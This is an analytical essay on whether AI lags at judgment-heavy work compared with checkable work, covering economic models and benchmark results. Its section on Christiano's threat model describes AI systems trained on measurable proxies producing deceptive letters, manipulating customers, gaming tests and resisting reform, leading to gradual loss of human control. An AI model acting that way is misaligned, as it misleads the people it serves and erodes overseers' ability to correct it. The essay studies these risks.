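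Alternatively, models may have the general skills but lack experience. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) questions the common assumption that once AI can do AI research by itself, it will soon be superhuman at everything. Ord similarly suggests that such a system might resemble a brilliant new graduate, who would be the best applicant for an entry-level job in journalism or finance but not ready to run Apple. He guesses that reaching a senior level could take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. Thousands of copies could pool what they learn about difficult clients, but they couldn't gain experience of a once-in-a-decade crash until one happened. On this view, the lag is temporary, but better training wouldn't necessarily shorten it much.

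### How to tell one curve from two

Early data can't easily settle the disagreement. In this invented example, the score for checkable work doubles each year at first and then slows. The score for judgment-heavy work is either one year behind or always half as high, and these two possibilities give the same numbers until growth slows.

| Year | Checkable work | Judgment-heavy work, one year behind | Judgment-heavy work, half as good |
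|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 60 | 40 | 30 |
| 5 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| 6 | 90 | 80 | 45 |

The last two columns are identical for three years because, while a score doubles every year, a score that is a year behind is also half as high. They differ only once progress on checkable work slows. If judgment-heavy work is just late, the delay stays at a year, but if it follows a lower curve, the delay grows and it never reaches some of the scores that checkable work does. Anthropic's figures cover about half a year, and Anthropic says progress has not yet slowed.

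The example also assumes that one scale fits both kinds of work. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, as temperature does, so a small rise in a benchmark score can reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. Anthropic runs a checkable test in which Claude speeds up a program that trains a small model, and the average speedup rose from about 3 times to about 52 times in a year. Nobody can say whether that is more or less progress than going from 51% to 64% on choosing the next step. Saying that both kinds of work follow "the same curve" can therefore mean little more than that both numbers went up.

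Pass-or-fail scores can hide progress. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tested whether 12 models, released over three years, could rebuild an experiment from a 2018 paper. Two players take turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, and a judge picks the winner after seeing six pixels. Almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, but from GPT-3.5 onward models met more and more of the author's 14 requirements for a correct version. Research ideas that still look useless could be improving in the same way. However, this was a single task, mostly coding, and its requirements could be written down.

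A better test would follow the same series of models for several years on pairs of tasks from the same field. OpenAI has published results for one such pair. GPT-5.2, now an old model, scored 77% on olympiad-style science problems and 25% on open-ended research tasks. One pair of scores shows a gap but not whether it is closing, and the research tasks may be harder. It would help to have experts compare the models' work with professionals' work, without knowing which was which, and to score both kinds of task by how many professionals the model beats.

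Researchers would also need to know what the models had practiced. Anthropic doesn't say how much of Claude's training involved choosing the next step in an investigation. If much of it did, the rise to 64% may reflect direct practice, with little skill spreading from other tasks. Controlled experiments avoid this problem because the researchers choose the training tasks.

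## The view that society will drift toward what can be measured

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, predicts that a society with powerful machine learning will drift toward the goals it can measure and gradually lose control of its future. This could happen without a sudden takeover by machines, although he worries about that too. If AI becomes much better at mathematics and code than at judgment-heavy work, people could use it for mathematics and code and keep exercising judgment themselves, but he argues that this arrangement won't last.

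### Persuading Bob and helping Bob

Christiano gives the example of a campaign that wants a voter called Bob to vote for Alice. The campaign can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or it can build a model that predicts Bob's behavior and search for whatever will get his vote. Helping Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice is harder. It may take years to see whether she brings about the kind of society he wants, so trial and error can't find the best way to help him, and whoever helps him has to understand the question.

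Trial and error works for any goal that people can easily measure over a short time. It can make a system very good at persuading people, but not at helping them find out what is true. It can also lower the number of reported crimes without preventing crime, or raise someone's wealth on paper without giving them more control over real resources.

Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, because a computer can test many more strategies than a person can. Suppose one fundraising letter in a thousand works by deceiving the reader, and that such letters raise more money than any honest one. A charity that tests 10 letters has about a 1% chance of including a deceptive one. If it has a model write and test 10,000, the chance is over 99.99%, so the letter that raises the most money will almost certainly be deceptive, even if nobody at the charity wants that.

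Christiano adds that institutions already favor goals that are easy to measure, so the new methods will strengthen an existing tendency. He offers no evidence, but the claim is plausible. A police chief, for example, can show the mayor a falling crime figure more easily than crimes that were prevented. For now, people also steer society by thinking and arguing about the future they want. Christiano expects this to matter less as trial and error improves the methods it competes with.

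The next step in the argument is that measurable goals stop tracking what they stand for. Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the example of people who care about health but measure their step count. Step count is a decent proxy for health, but it stops being one if someone straps the counter to a dog. Similarly, Christiano thinks companies now make profits by giving customers something of value, but that if they optimized hard enough for profit, they would find it more profitable to manipulate customers and capture regulators. Investors who tried to do good with their profits would end up with advisers who merely convinced them that they were succeeding.

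People will notice some of these failures and correct them. The charity could add a filter that catches 99% of deceptive letters. With 10,000 letters, the chance that at least one gets through falls to about 10%, but with a million letters it is back above 99.99%. Christiano thinks that designing better proxies and restrictions will eventually become too hard for human reasoning. People would then design them by trial and error too, which again requires something to measure. By then, millions of systems pursuing simple goals would also be resisting any large reform.

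People might never all agree that things had gone wrong. They really would be getting richer for a while, and a country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Societies have always used flawed proxies and have often managed to replace them, so the argument depends heavily on the claim that correction will fail this time.

### Watch time is checkable

Karpathy's list of verifiable tasks includes mathematics, code and the amount of time people spend watching videos. Watch time is a good example of a checkable proxy. A program can record it to the second, so a developer can train a system to increase it, but it is much harder to measure whether viewers are glad they watched.

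Watch time meets most of Wei's conditions for a verifiable task, but if the aim is to give people a good evening, it fails the condition that the score must closely track quality.

Verifier's law suggests that AI will be weak at judgment-heavy work because good verifiers for it are scarce. But if the work has a checkable proxy, AI may become extremely good at the proxy, and people may use it widely because its scores are excellent. The harm would then come from AI being very good at pursuing the wrong goal.

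### Has this happened before?

In the late 1940s, the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, which made a wide class of optimization problems solvable in practice. He later used it to plan his own diet, and told his wife that he would eat whatever the IBM 701 computer recommended. The first diet included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next diet included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds he gave up and chose a common-sense diet.

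Critics of Christiano think people usually try a new method on everything, soon notice where it doesn't work, and stop using it there. Computers are very good at arithmetic, but they haven't made people stop caring about love or justice.

Christiano's defenders reply that Dantzig's computer only gave recommendations, which he could ignore. Systems that act on their own can do damage before anyone notices, and their mistakes may be subtler. Some defenders also think the argument applies only once AI runs most of the economy. Because that has never happened, there are no historical counterexamples, but the argument is also hard to test in advance. A better reply may be that the computer's mistake was obvious. Anyone can see that 500 gallons of vinegar doesn't belong in a diet, but a voter misled by a skillful campaign may never find out.

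Another objection is that a gradual drift should already have been visible by the end of the 2010s, when machine learning was widely used. Defenders of the view answered that AI still had little effect on the economy. That answer is much weaker now, so evidence from today's systems should count for more.

They also pointed to social media. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a system trained to maximize clicks can learn to make its users' views more extreme, because people with extreme views are more predictable. This would be a small version of what Christiano fears. But the claim is disputed, and Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, has said the company changed its approach.

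Critics also ask why measurability should matter more than AI's other limits. In 2019, machine learning also struggled with cause and effect and with subjects that lacked large labeled datasets, and one could imagine a disaster arising from each. Defenders expected researchers to overcome those limits sooner than the difficulty of getting AI to do what people mean, and not just what they measure. They were right that the need for labeled data would shrink, since pretraining uses ordinary text. It is less certain that the measurement problem will last. If skill spreads from checkable tasks to judgment-heavy ones, as Amodei expects, AI could become better at helping Bob as well as at persuading him, though someone would still have to want it to help him.

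Even people who find the argument convincing disagree about what it predicts. Christiano thinks AI would probably still make people richer in absolute terms, but that they would lose their share of influence over the future. One defender pictured a world where everyone lives very well but no longer controls where the world is heading. He described this to about six people interested in AI safety, and none of them shared the picture, though they found the argument convincing as a story about life getting worse.

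### Smarter agents and hidden work

The economist Robin Hanson made a different objection in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019). In economics, an agent is someone you pay to act for you. Agents often know things their employers don't, and can use this to earn extra money or deliver less than the employer wanted. Hanson finds it plausible that these losses grow in proportion to the value of the work. If an employer loses $10 of the $100 of value that one agent creates, it might lose $100 with an agent who creates $1,000, but it would still be much better off.

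Christiano's argument works only if the losses grow so much faster than the value that people end up worse off overall. Hanson knows of nothing in the large economic literature on agents that supports this. Models in that literature usually assume perfectly rational agents, which are as smart as agents can be, and typically show only modest losses. He gives the example of a rich twelve-year-old who needs someone to manage a fortune, and argues that it is far from obvious the child would do worse with a more capable manager.

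Defenders of Christiano say that economists have studied situations very different from the ones he describes, so their findings may not apply. Hanson calls this kind of reply a generic excuse for ignoring a literature. But in his own summary of the research, agents cause more trouble when more of what they do is hidden and when information about the results is noisier, which suggests a stronger reply. Christiano fears that AI will take over a growing amount of work whose real results people can't see. If he is right, the literature Hanson cites gives some reason to expect larger losses, though not necessarily catastrophic ones.

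### The cost of doing a task and the cost of checking it

How much work will people be unable to check? Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, built an economic model around this question. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) The model gives each task two costs:

cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × knowledge)

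cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay ÷ expert's experience

A task's complexity reflects how many things one would have to measure to do it well. Knowledge includes public knowledge and a firm's private data. More computing power or knowledge makes every task cheaper to automate.

The feedback delay is how long it takes to find out whether the work was good. It is milliseconds for an error that stops a program from compiling, but years for an investment in a new company. Reading the investment proposal may take an hour, but whoever approves it is responsible until the outcome is known, and the model includes that whole period in the cost of checking. Experienced people can check work faster because they can often foresee the outcome. They also earn more, so an expert with twice the experience and three times the wage costs 1.5 times as much per check.

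A firm automates a task if the cost to automate is below *w*, the wage it would otherwise pay a person. It can afford to verify the result if the cost to verify is below *B*, the most it is willing to spend on checking. Catalini and colleagues then define four quantities:

- agent measurability, *m*_A, is the share of all tasks that are cheap enough to automate
- human measurability, *m*_H, is the share that are cheap enough to verify
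- the verifiable share, *s*_v, is the share that are both
- the measurability gap is *m*_A − *m*_H

Agent measurability roughly means "checkable in training", because automating a task requires a measure of success that a machine can use. Human measurability roughly means "checkable in use". The gap is the difference between how far each extends.

### Four tasks in four zones

The two thresholds divide tasks into four zones. In this invented example, a person would charge $200 for each task, and a firm would spend up to $100 to check it.

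| Task | Cost to automate | Cost to verify | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a shop's invoices to its bank statements | $2 | $10 | Safe industrial |
| Write a retirement plan for a couple in their thirties | $5 | $4,000 | Runaway risk |
| Tune a piano | $3,000 | $20 | Human artisan |
| Settle a feud between siblings who inherited a farm | $5,000 | $2,000 | Pure tacit |

A firm can safely automate its invoices because it can afford to check them. Tuning a piano would take an expensive robot, though anyone with a good ear can judge the result. Settling a feud between siblings is too hard to automate, and also too hard to verify because a truce can collapse years later.

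The retirement plan is the dangerous case because a model can easily write one that looks professional and pleases the couple, and those are the only results anyone can measure soon. It may take thirty years to find out whether the plan is good.

The gap can understate the risk. Suppose that out of 100 equally important tasks, 40 are in the safe industrial zone, 20 in the runaway risk zone, 25 in the human artisan zone and 15 in the pure tacit zone. Then *m*_A is 60% and *m*_H is 65%, so the gap is −5 points, even though a fifth of the tasks are cheap to automate and too expensive to check. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the gap can be negative, and that the risk comes from *m*_A − *s*_v, which is 20 points here. The two measures converge as automation spreads. If AI could cheaply do all 100 tasks and checking got no cheaper, both would be 35 points.

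They expect the gap to widen because computing power keeps growing, while checking depends on people's time and experience. They also think AI will erode that experience by taking over the junior work that trains experts and by learning from experts' corrections.

### Why a firm would sell work it can't check

Suppose the firm switches from human advisers to AI for its retirement plans and charges its clients the same price. It saves $195 per plan. But 2% of the AI's plans contain a mistake that a human adviser would have avoided, and each mistake costs the client $20,000, so the average harm is $400 per plan. Most clients discover the mistake too late to prove whose fault it was, so the firm pays for only a tenth of the harm.

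| | Per plan |
|---|---|
| Saved by the firm | $195 |
| Harm paid for by the firm | $40 |
| Firm's net gain | $155 |
| Harm left to clients | $360 |
| Total loss to firm and clients together | $205 |

The firm makes money this way, but its clients lose more than it gains. A more careful rival would have higher costs and would struggle to charge more if clients couldn't tell its plans from the AI's.

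Catalini and colleagues call this kind of damage a "Trojan Horse" externality. An externality is a harm that falls on someone other than the person who causes it, such as pollution from a factory. Unlike pollution, this harm is hard to spot, because a bad retirement plan looks just like a good one. Their own examples include a program that passes all its tests but contains a deep security flaw, and a tutoring system that keeps students happy by giving them the answers. These are the failing proxies Christiano describes, and a firm might knowingly take the risk because the harm falls on others.

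In the model, the amount of damage is

(1 − alignment) × (1 − verified share of AI work) × amount of AI work

Alignment measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the AI's work matches what people intended. In the example with 100 tasks, AI can cheaply do 60 and people can afford to check 40 of those, which leaves one third unverified. With alignment at 0.9 and 300 units of AI work, the damage is (1 − 0.9) × ⅓ × 300, or 10 units. Tripling the amount of AI work triples the damage if nothing else changes. In the worst case, which the paper calls a Hollow Economy, measured output grows rapidly while people get less and less of what they wanted.

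Making firms pay for the harm would change their incentives. If the retirement firm had to cover half of it, or $200 per plan, it would lose money by switching to AI. It still wouldn't pay $4,000 to check each plan, so it would go back to human advisers until somebody found a cheaper check. According to MIT Sloan, Catalini doubts that calls to limit AI to assisting people will withstand competitive pressure to deploy it. He would rather build checking into how people use these systems, for example by investing in tools that monitor AI output.

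### What the model takes for granted

The futures magazine Farsight describes the paper as an economic model, a scenario, a warning and a set of recommendations. The model shows what would follow if checking stayed expensive while automation got cheap. Its core contains no measurements of either cost for real tasks, so it can't show how large the gap is or how fast it is growing. It also takes wages and checking budgets as given. The authors leave the full mathematics of several extensions, including how liability affects those budgets, to a later version.

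Some of its assumptions make unverified AI work look worse than it may be. It assumes that AI work adds to useful output only if it has been verified, while human work counts in full. A good retirement plan from an AI therefore counts for nothing if nobody has checked it. Yet it also takes thirty years to find out how well a human adviser's plan worked, and clients accept the plan because they trust the adviser's training and reputation, or because they can sue. If AI systems could earn trust in similar ways, such as through long track records on similar cases, some of their unverified work would be worth having.

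The model also simplifies why checking is hard by including only one feature of the task, the delay before feedback arrives. That fits the retirement plan, but not a town's decision about whether to move a war memorial, because residents may never agree on whether the town chose well.

The most important assumption is that checking remains tied to human time. This is partly true by definition, because once a program can do a check, such as running a test on code, the authors count it as execution rather than verification. The checking that remains must then need a person, but the definition doesn't show how much will remain. If people keep finding ways to turn judgment into tests that a program can run, that amount could shrink even as AI takes on more work.

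Firms could also have one AI check another. The authors accept that this would get cheaper as computing power grows, and that it would appear to close the gap. But they assume it would actually make matters worse, because the two systems would tend to have the same blind spots. Suppose an AI makes mistakes in 10% of retirement plans. If a second AI misses one mistake in ten, only 1% of all plans go out with an undetected mistake. If it has the same blind spots and misses eight in ten, 8% do, and the firm may be more confident in them than if nobody had checked. The authors' model assumes that this penalty is large. To measure it, researchers would need to give AI checkers work with known mistakes, including mistakes made by closely related models, and count how many they miss.

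## The view that human judgment gains value as checkable work gets cheap

When people use two things together and one becomes cheap, the other usually becomes more valuable, as cheap printers raised the demand for ink. If checkable work and judgment are used together in this way, money and talent should move toward judgment without anyone planning it. Many economists see this effect as a force against the outcome Christiano expects, in which hard-to-measure goals lose out as machines get better at pursuing measurable ones. Even Catalini and colleagues, who fear that a large amount of AI work will go unchecked, expect investment to shift toward work that can't yet be measured.

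### What a bank needs to know besides the odds

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, treat AI as a technology for prediction, which uses information people have to produce information they lack. A decision also takes judgment, which they define narrowly as working out how good or bad each possible result would be. One of their examples is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment that may be fraudulent.

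Suppose the payment is $500 and an AI puts the chance of fraud at 10%. Approving it has an expected cost of $50. Refusing it does harm only if the payment is honest, which is 90% likely. If annoying an honest customer costs the bank $20, refusing has an expected cost of $18, so the bank should refuse. If a loyal customer is stranded abroad and turning them away would cost $100, refusing has an expected cost of $90, so the bank should approve. The AI can make the 10% more accurate, but someone still has to estimate how much the bank would lose by refusing an honest customer.

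In their model, prediction and judgment are complements (each makes the other more valuable) as long as judgment isn't too difficult. They add that much depends on whether better predictions lead to automated decisions. If the bank's AI knew for certain which payments were fraudulent, the decision could be automated, because the bank would never need to weigh one mistake against the other. Most decisions that rely heavily on judgment wouldn't become so simple. Someone who knew exactly how two jobs would turn out would still have to decide how much security to give up for interesting work.

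### Finding the next improvement

In a later paper, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, split judgment in two. Payoff judgment is knowing what to do in a given situation. Opportunity judgment is noticing that something could be better. In the simplest version of their model, a worker looks for an improvement, carries it out and looks again, stopping when nothing more comes to mind. If the worker finds the next improvement with probability γ, and each is worth *M* after the cost of the effort, then

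expected value of the work = *M* × γ ÷ (1 − γ)

A designer who finds the next improvement half the time can expect to make one improvement before getting stuck, while one who finds it 80% of the time can expect to make four. If new software raises the value of each improvement from $100 to $300, the value of the first designer's work rises from $100 to $300 and the second's from $400 to $1,200, so the gap between them triples from $300 to $900.

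Payoff judgment is less certain to gain value, because people put in less effort when they have a good tool. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 85% of cases correctly by working hard, and 80% by relying on software that saves hours a day. The software may well be worth having, but it is worth least to the doctors who are best at choosing treatments, because they would have made the best use of the extra correct diagnoses.

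Few studies separate these skills. Agrawal and colleagues cite an experiment that gave an AI tool to randomly chosen participants in a university debating competition. The tool helped weaker debaters to be clearer, while it helped stronger ones to be more credible and to rebut their opponents, which looks more like judgment. In Kenya, AI business advice did not help the worst-performing small firms. But most workplace studies find that less skilled workers gain the most. The model is consistent with this too, because it predicts that a tool first narrows the differences between workers by replacing skill at carrying out tasks, then widens them as differences in judgment come to matter more. So far there is little evidence for the second phase.

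### If AI supplies the judgment too

The example with the two designers assumes that software doesn't help anyone find improvements. If an AI helped both designers find the next improvement 80% of the time, each would produce $1,200 of work and the better designer's advantage would disappear. Catalini and colleagues raise this objection. They think AI agents that can plan, act and learn are taking over the judgment that people supply in such models.

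Agrawal and his co-authors answer that fully automating a task requires someone to fix the system's judgment in advance, so the system will miss things that a person on the spot would notice. These small misses add up. If the better designer has an 80% chance of finding each improvement, a system that is 90% as likely to find it has a 72% chance, and will make about 2.6 improvements on average instead of 4. Better tools could make full automation less attractive, because the system would have to outperform a person with a good tool. They note that AT&T took nearly 100 years to automate its call switching completely.

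That describes a telephone exchange better than a current AI agent, which can abandon a plan halfway through a task. If a system had 98% of the designer's chance, it would make about 3.6 improvements, and its lower cost could easily make up the difference. The argument therefore depends on the size of the shortfall, which is an assumption of the model.

The 2019 chapter explicitly makes a stronger assumption, that only people can judge payoffs. According to the chapter, AI had no way at the time to work out what people value, apart from simple experiments in closed environments. RLHF now does this crudely by training a reward model on people's choices. The reward model is only a proxy, but so are some human judgments of payoffs, such as a bank manager's estimate of what an annoyed customer costs the bank.

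Humans might still have some role. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (Hill, 2026) separates four activities whose costs need not fall together: predicting what will happen, evaluating something against a criterion, judging which considerations matter, and authorizing action. Machines may soon make evaluation very cheap. A firm that now checks a tenth of its transactions could then check all of them, but it wouldn't have ten times as much reason for confidence, because AI evaluators tend to make the same mistakes. Hill cites a study in which nine AI judges together provided about as much information as two independent votes.

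*Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) argues that competent-looking judgment is already becoming abundant, while verification and legitimacy are scarce. If so, people could keep the final say because someone has to answer for the decision. But a manager who approves 500 AI recommendations a day is paid to take the blame when they are wrong, and may exercise very little judgment.

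### Why slow work takes a growing share of spending

The second argument depends only on judgment improving more slowly than checkable work. In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with slow productivity growth tend to take up a growing share of the economy, a pattern known as Baumol's cost disease.

Suppose designing a house takes 50 hours of structural calculations, which a program can check, and 50 hours of working out with the family how they want to live. Every house needs both kinds of work, and both cost the same per hour. AI then cuts the calculations from 50 hours to 5.

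| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of calculations | 50 | 5 |
| Hours of judgment | 50 | 50 |
| Total hours per house | 100 | 55 |
| Judgment's share of spending | 50% | 91% |

One hundred hours of work used to produce one design and now produces about 1.8, so it also includes 82% more judgment. If the calculations took no time, 100 hours would still produce only two designs, because each needs 50 hours of judgment.

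Aghion, Jones and Jones apply this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In one of their examples, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, until people do almost none. Workers still receive about two thirds of national income, because the few tasks left to them are essential and everything else has become cheap.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks weak links. They calculate that infinitely productive software would add only about 2% to US output, because software makes up about 2% of the economy. Infinite productivity in cognitive work worth a third of the economy would add 18%. Both figures are calculated with the output of all other work held fixed, so they leave out anything the freed workers go on to produce. In the house example, the whole gain comes from people moving from calculations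 to judgment, so the eventual effect could be considerably larger.

The history of computing offers some support for this view. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones, a co-author of both papers, notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. Although a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

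The pattern lasts only while judgment stays slow. If AI later made the conversations with the family ten times as productive too, a house would take 10 hours and judgment's share would fall back to 50%. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) shows that an economy whose tasks complement one another can still become fully automated if machines keep getting better at every task as data accumulates. Past trends may not show whether this will happen. When Jones and Tonetti projected them forward, growth looked nearly the same for 75 years whether machines eventually took over every task or all but a few.

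### When buyers take the cheap version

The house example also assumes that nobody will accept more calculation in place of judgment. Economists measure how readily people switch between two things by the elasticity of substitution. At zero, buyers always want the two in the same proportion. At 2, a 1% fall in the relative price of one raises the amount they buy of it, relative to the other, by about 2%. If the calculations become ten times cheaper, judgment's share of spending depends heavily on this number:

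| Elasticity of substitution | Judgment's share, starting from 50% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 76% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 9% |

If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, the conclusion reverses and the cheap service displaces human judgment. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) set the elasticity between tasks at 0.5, but acknowledge that estimates range from below 1 to above it. Those estimates also cover broad kinds of work, so they are of little use in predicting whether a family would settle for a standard house with flawless calculations.

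Buyers who can't see quality may switch to AI even when they shouldn't, like the clients who couldn't tell an AI's retirement plan from a careful adviser's. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) ran experiments on markets where an expert seller, such as a mechanic, knows what the buyer needs and the buyer can't tell whether the advice is honest. When AI agents played both roles in one-off deals, only a liability rule, which makes experts answerable for inadequate service, solved the problem. Markets between people worked much better than AI markets when there was no such rule, but worse when there was one. Whether buyers pay what honest judgment is worth may therefore depend on the law as well as on how scarce that judgment is.

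### Who can still pay for it

In the house example, judgment makes up a larger share of spending, but it has become more expensive only relative to calculations. Buyers still pay for 50 hours of it, and the whole design costs 45% less. Those whose incomes hold up can therefore afford more judgment and more calculations.

But some incomes may fall. In the most extreme of the scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Pay is then 11.5% lower in cognitive occupations than it would have been without AI, and 34% higher in all other occupations. Sitting up at night with someone who has dementia is a job that takes patience and judgment. An office worker who pays someone to do this for a parent would have to work about 50% longer to pay for each hour of care than they would have without AI. Workers' share of national income also falls, from 60% to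 45%, so much of the gain goes to people who own capital.

In this scenario, cognitive occupations, which include managers and professionals, lose ground to construction workers and electricians, so the work that gains value isn't mainly what people call judgment. The model gives everyone in cognitive work the same wage, so it can't show whether the managers with the best judgment would do well. It also leaves out rapid advances in robotics, which could lower electricians' pay too.

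### Slow progress is still progress

A third argument is that judgment-heavy work will lag, but that this won't make anyone worse off. If software engineering becomes 100 times as productive over a decade and marriage counseling improves by only 5%, couples still get slightly better counseling than before.

They may gain more than that if AI takes over the counselor's other work. Agglomerations' *The Last Ten Per Cent* points out that a radiologist relieved of routine sorting can spend longer on difficult diagnoses. Suppose a doctor spends four hours a day on paperwork and six seeing 18 patients for 20 minutes each. If AI does the paperwork, each patient can have about 33 minutes. The clinic could instead book 30 patients for 20 minutes each, and that benefit would be easier to show in its accounts. This would help the 12 extra patients, but appointments would be no longer than before.

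Slow fields may not improve at all. Jones and Tonetti assume that people get 0.5% better each year at the tasks machines haven't taken over, a rate at which doubling takes about 139 years. They chose that figure largely by introspection. They could estimate only the combined growth from people getting better at their tasks and from all other sources except machines, using US data since 1950. Their main estimate was at most −0.1% a year. They reconcile the two figures by assuming the other sources shrank by 0.6% a year.

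A field can also serve people worse while the best work in it improves. If couples leave a good counselor for a cheaper app that always agrees with whichever partner is typing, they are worse off, even though counselors are better than they used to be.

A field that lags also suffers direct harm when people use advances in a faster field against it. Jones warns that weak links may delay AI's benefits while bringing forward its dangers, since someone could use an AI that is superhuman at software to hack a virology lab long before AI has transformed the economy. Similarly, Christiano's voter, Bob, may have become 5% better at weighing up candidates, but he is worse off if campaigns have become ten times better at misleading him.

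## How large the gap is in today's systems

The four views differ on how much worse AI is at judgment-heavy work than at checkable work, and on whether the gap will close. One way to find out is to give models work that professionals are paid to do and have people compare the results.

### Freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 finished projects for the *Remote Labor Index*, most of them from freelancers who sold samples of their past work. The projects span 23 categories, including game development, architecture and data analysis, and half took the professional more than 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and three evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if most of them think its work meets the brief at least as well and that a reasonable client would accept it.

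In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, mostly cheap ones that together were worth 1.2% of the total fees. A year later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gave that model's score as 41.3%, up from 17.9% for the previous version, Fable 5.1. The company's Opus 5.5 scored 21.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%.

Anthropic's table doesn't break down results by type of project, but Mazeika and colleagues describe what the early agents got right and wrong. The few successes included sound effects for a retro video game, advertisements, logos, written reports and code for interactive charts. The failures included an 8-second video where the client wanted 8 minutes, floor plans that didn't match the client's sketches, and a house that changed shape from one picture to the next. Verifier's law would not have predicted that agents would succeed with logos, whose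 quality nobody can write a test for, and fail on the length of a video, which a program can easily measure.

Many of the failures also had causes other than poor judgment. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' work, missing parts in 35.7%, corrupted files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%, and some work had more than one of these problems. Just over half of the work was therefore not marked as poor quality. Later agents could in principle have scored above 41.3% just by learning to finish the job and save files properly. The actual effect is probably smaller, since a half-finished design may turn out ugly once finished. Still, the rise from 2.5% can't be attributed to better judgment alone.

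The index also leaves out a lot of judgment-heavy work. It excludes jobs whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking, and jobs that involve talking to a client or working in a team. Counseling and negotiation are therefore missing, so an agent could score 100% and still be bad at both.

### Office work

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (2025) covers 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy. Its tasks take an expert 7 hours on average and include preparing legal briefs, slide decks and sales forecasts. Epoch AI explains that an expert in the field ranks the model's work against a professional's without knowing which is which.

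Models did far better here than on the freelance projects. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that in September 2025 Claude Opus 4.1 came close to matching professionals in nearly all sectors, and did particularly well in retail, wholesale and government. Arora's *GDPVAL* (2025) discusses a score of 70.9% from December 2025. The benchmark's leaderboard publishes one score that counts only wins and another that also counts ties, so a model that wins 40 comparisons, ties 20 and loses 40 gets 40% on the first and 60% on the second.

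In the autumn of 2025, AI scored close to professionals on one benchmark of paid work and close to zero on another. Mazeika and colleagues note that GDPval tests tasks that many professions share, such as writing and web search, while their own index tests whole projects. Transformer similarly found that models did best on discrete, well-defined jobs. Checkability doesn't explain the difference between the two benchmarks very well, since a legal brief is hard for a program to score, but the model has everything it needs to write one.

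Presentation may also affect the scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons when the work was plain text, 45% when it was an Excel file and 48% when it was a PowerPoint deck. GDPval's graders consider style and layout as well as correctness, and plain text has little layout. But the plain-text tasks may differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that graders reward presentation.

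### Forecasting and diagnosis

Some work lies between the two poles because it takes judgment to do but has an answer that arrives later. Forecasting is a good example. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly puts a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the best bots, on questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals:

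| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The scale is logarithmic, so a lead of 20 points means the professionals typically put about 22% more probability on what actually happened, for example 61% where the bots put 50%. A lead of 0.26 points is the difference between 50.1% and 50%. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time.

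The tie was between a team of the professionals and a team of the best bots. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, and a team of all 274 bots lost by about 12 points. But in July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also found that the best models had probably caught up with superforecasters, who are people with exceptional forecasting records.

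Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a system that diagnoses cases step by step, asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for general physicians who could look things up. On more ordinary emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

The study didn't include specialists, who would normally handle the hard cases in a hospital. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the study was a simulation, which can't establish whether patients would do better, and that a hospital study is planned. The result is still impressive for the emergency cases, where general physicians are a fairer comparison.

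This gap may exist because some answers can be checked, or because some subjects suit AI better. Forecasting suggests that subject matter is a weak explanation. Elections and wars have little in common with algebra, yet AI models have improved at predicting them. In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville argued that models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) now thinks they are close.

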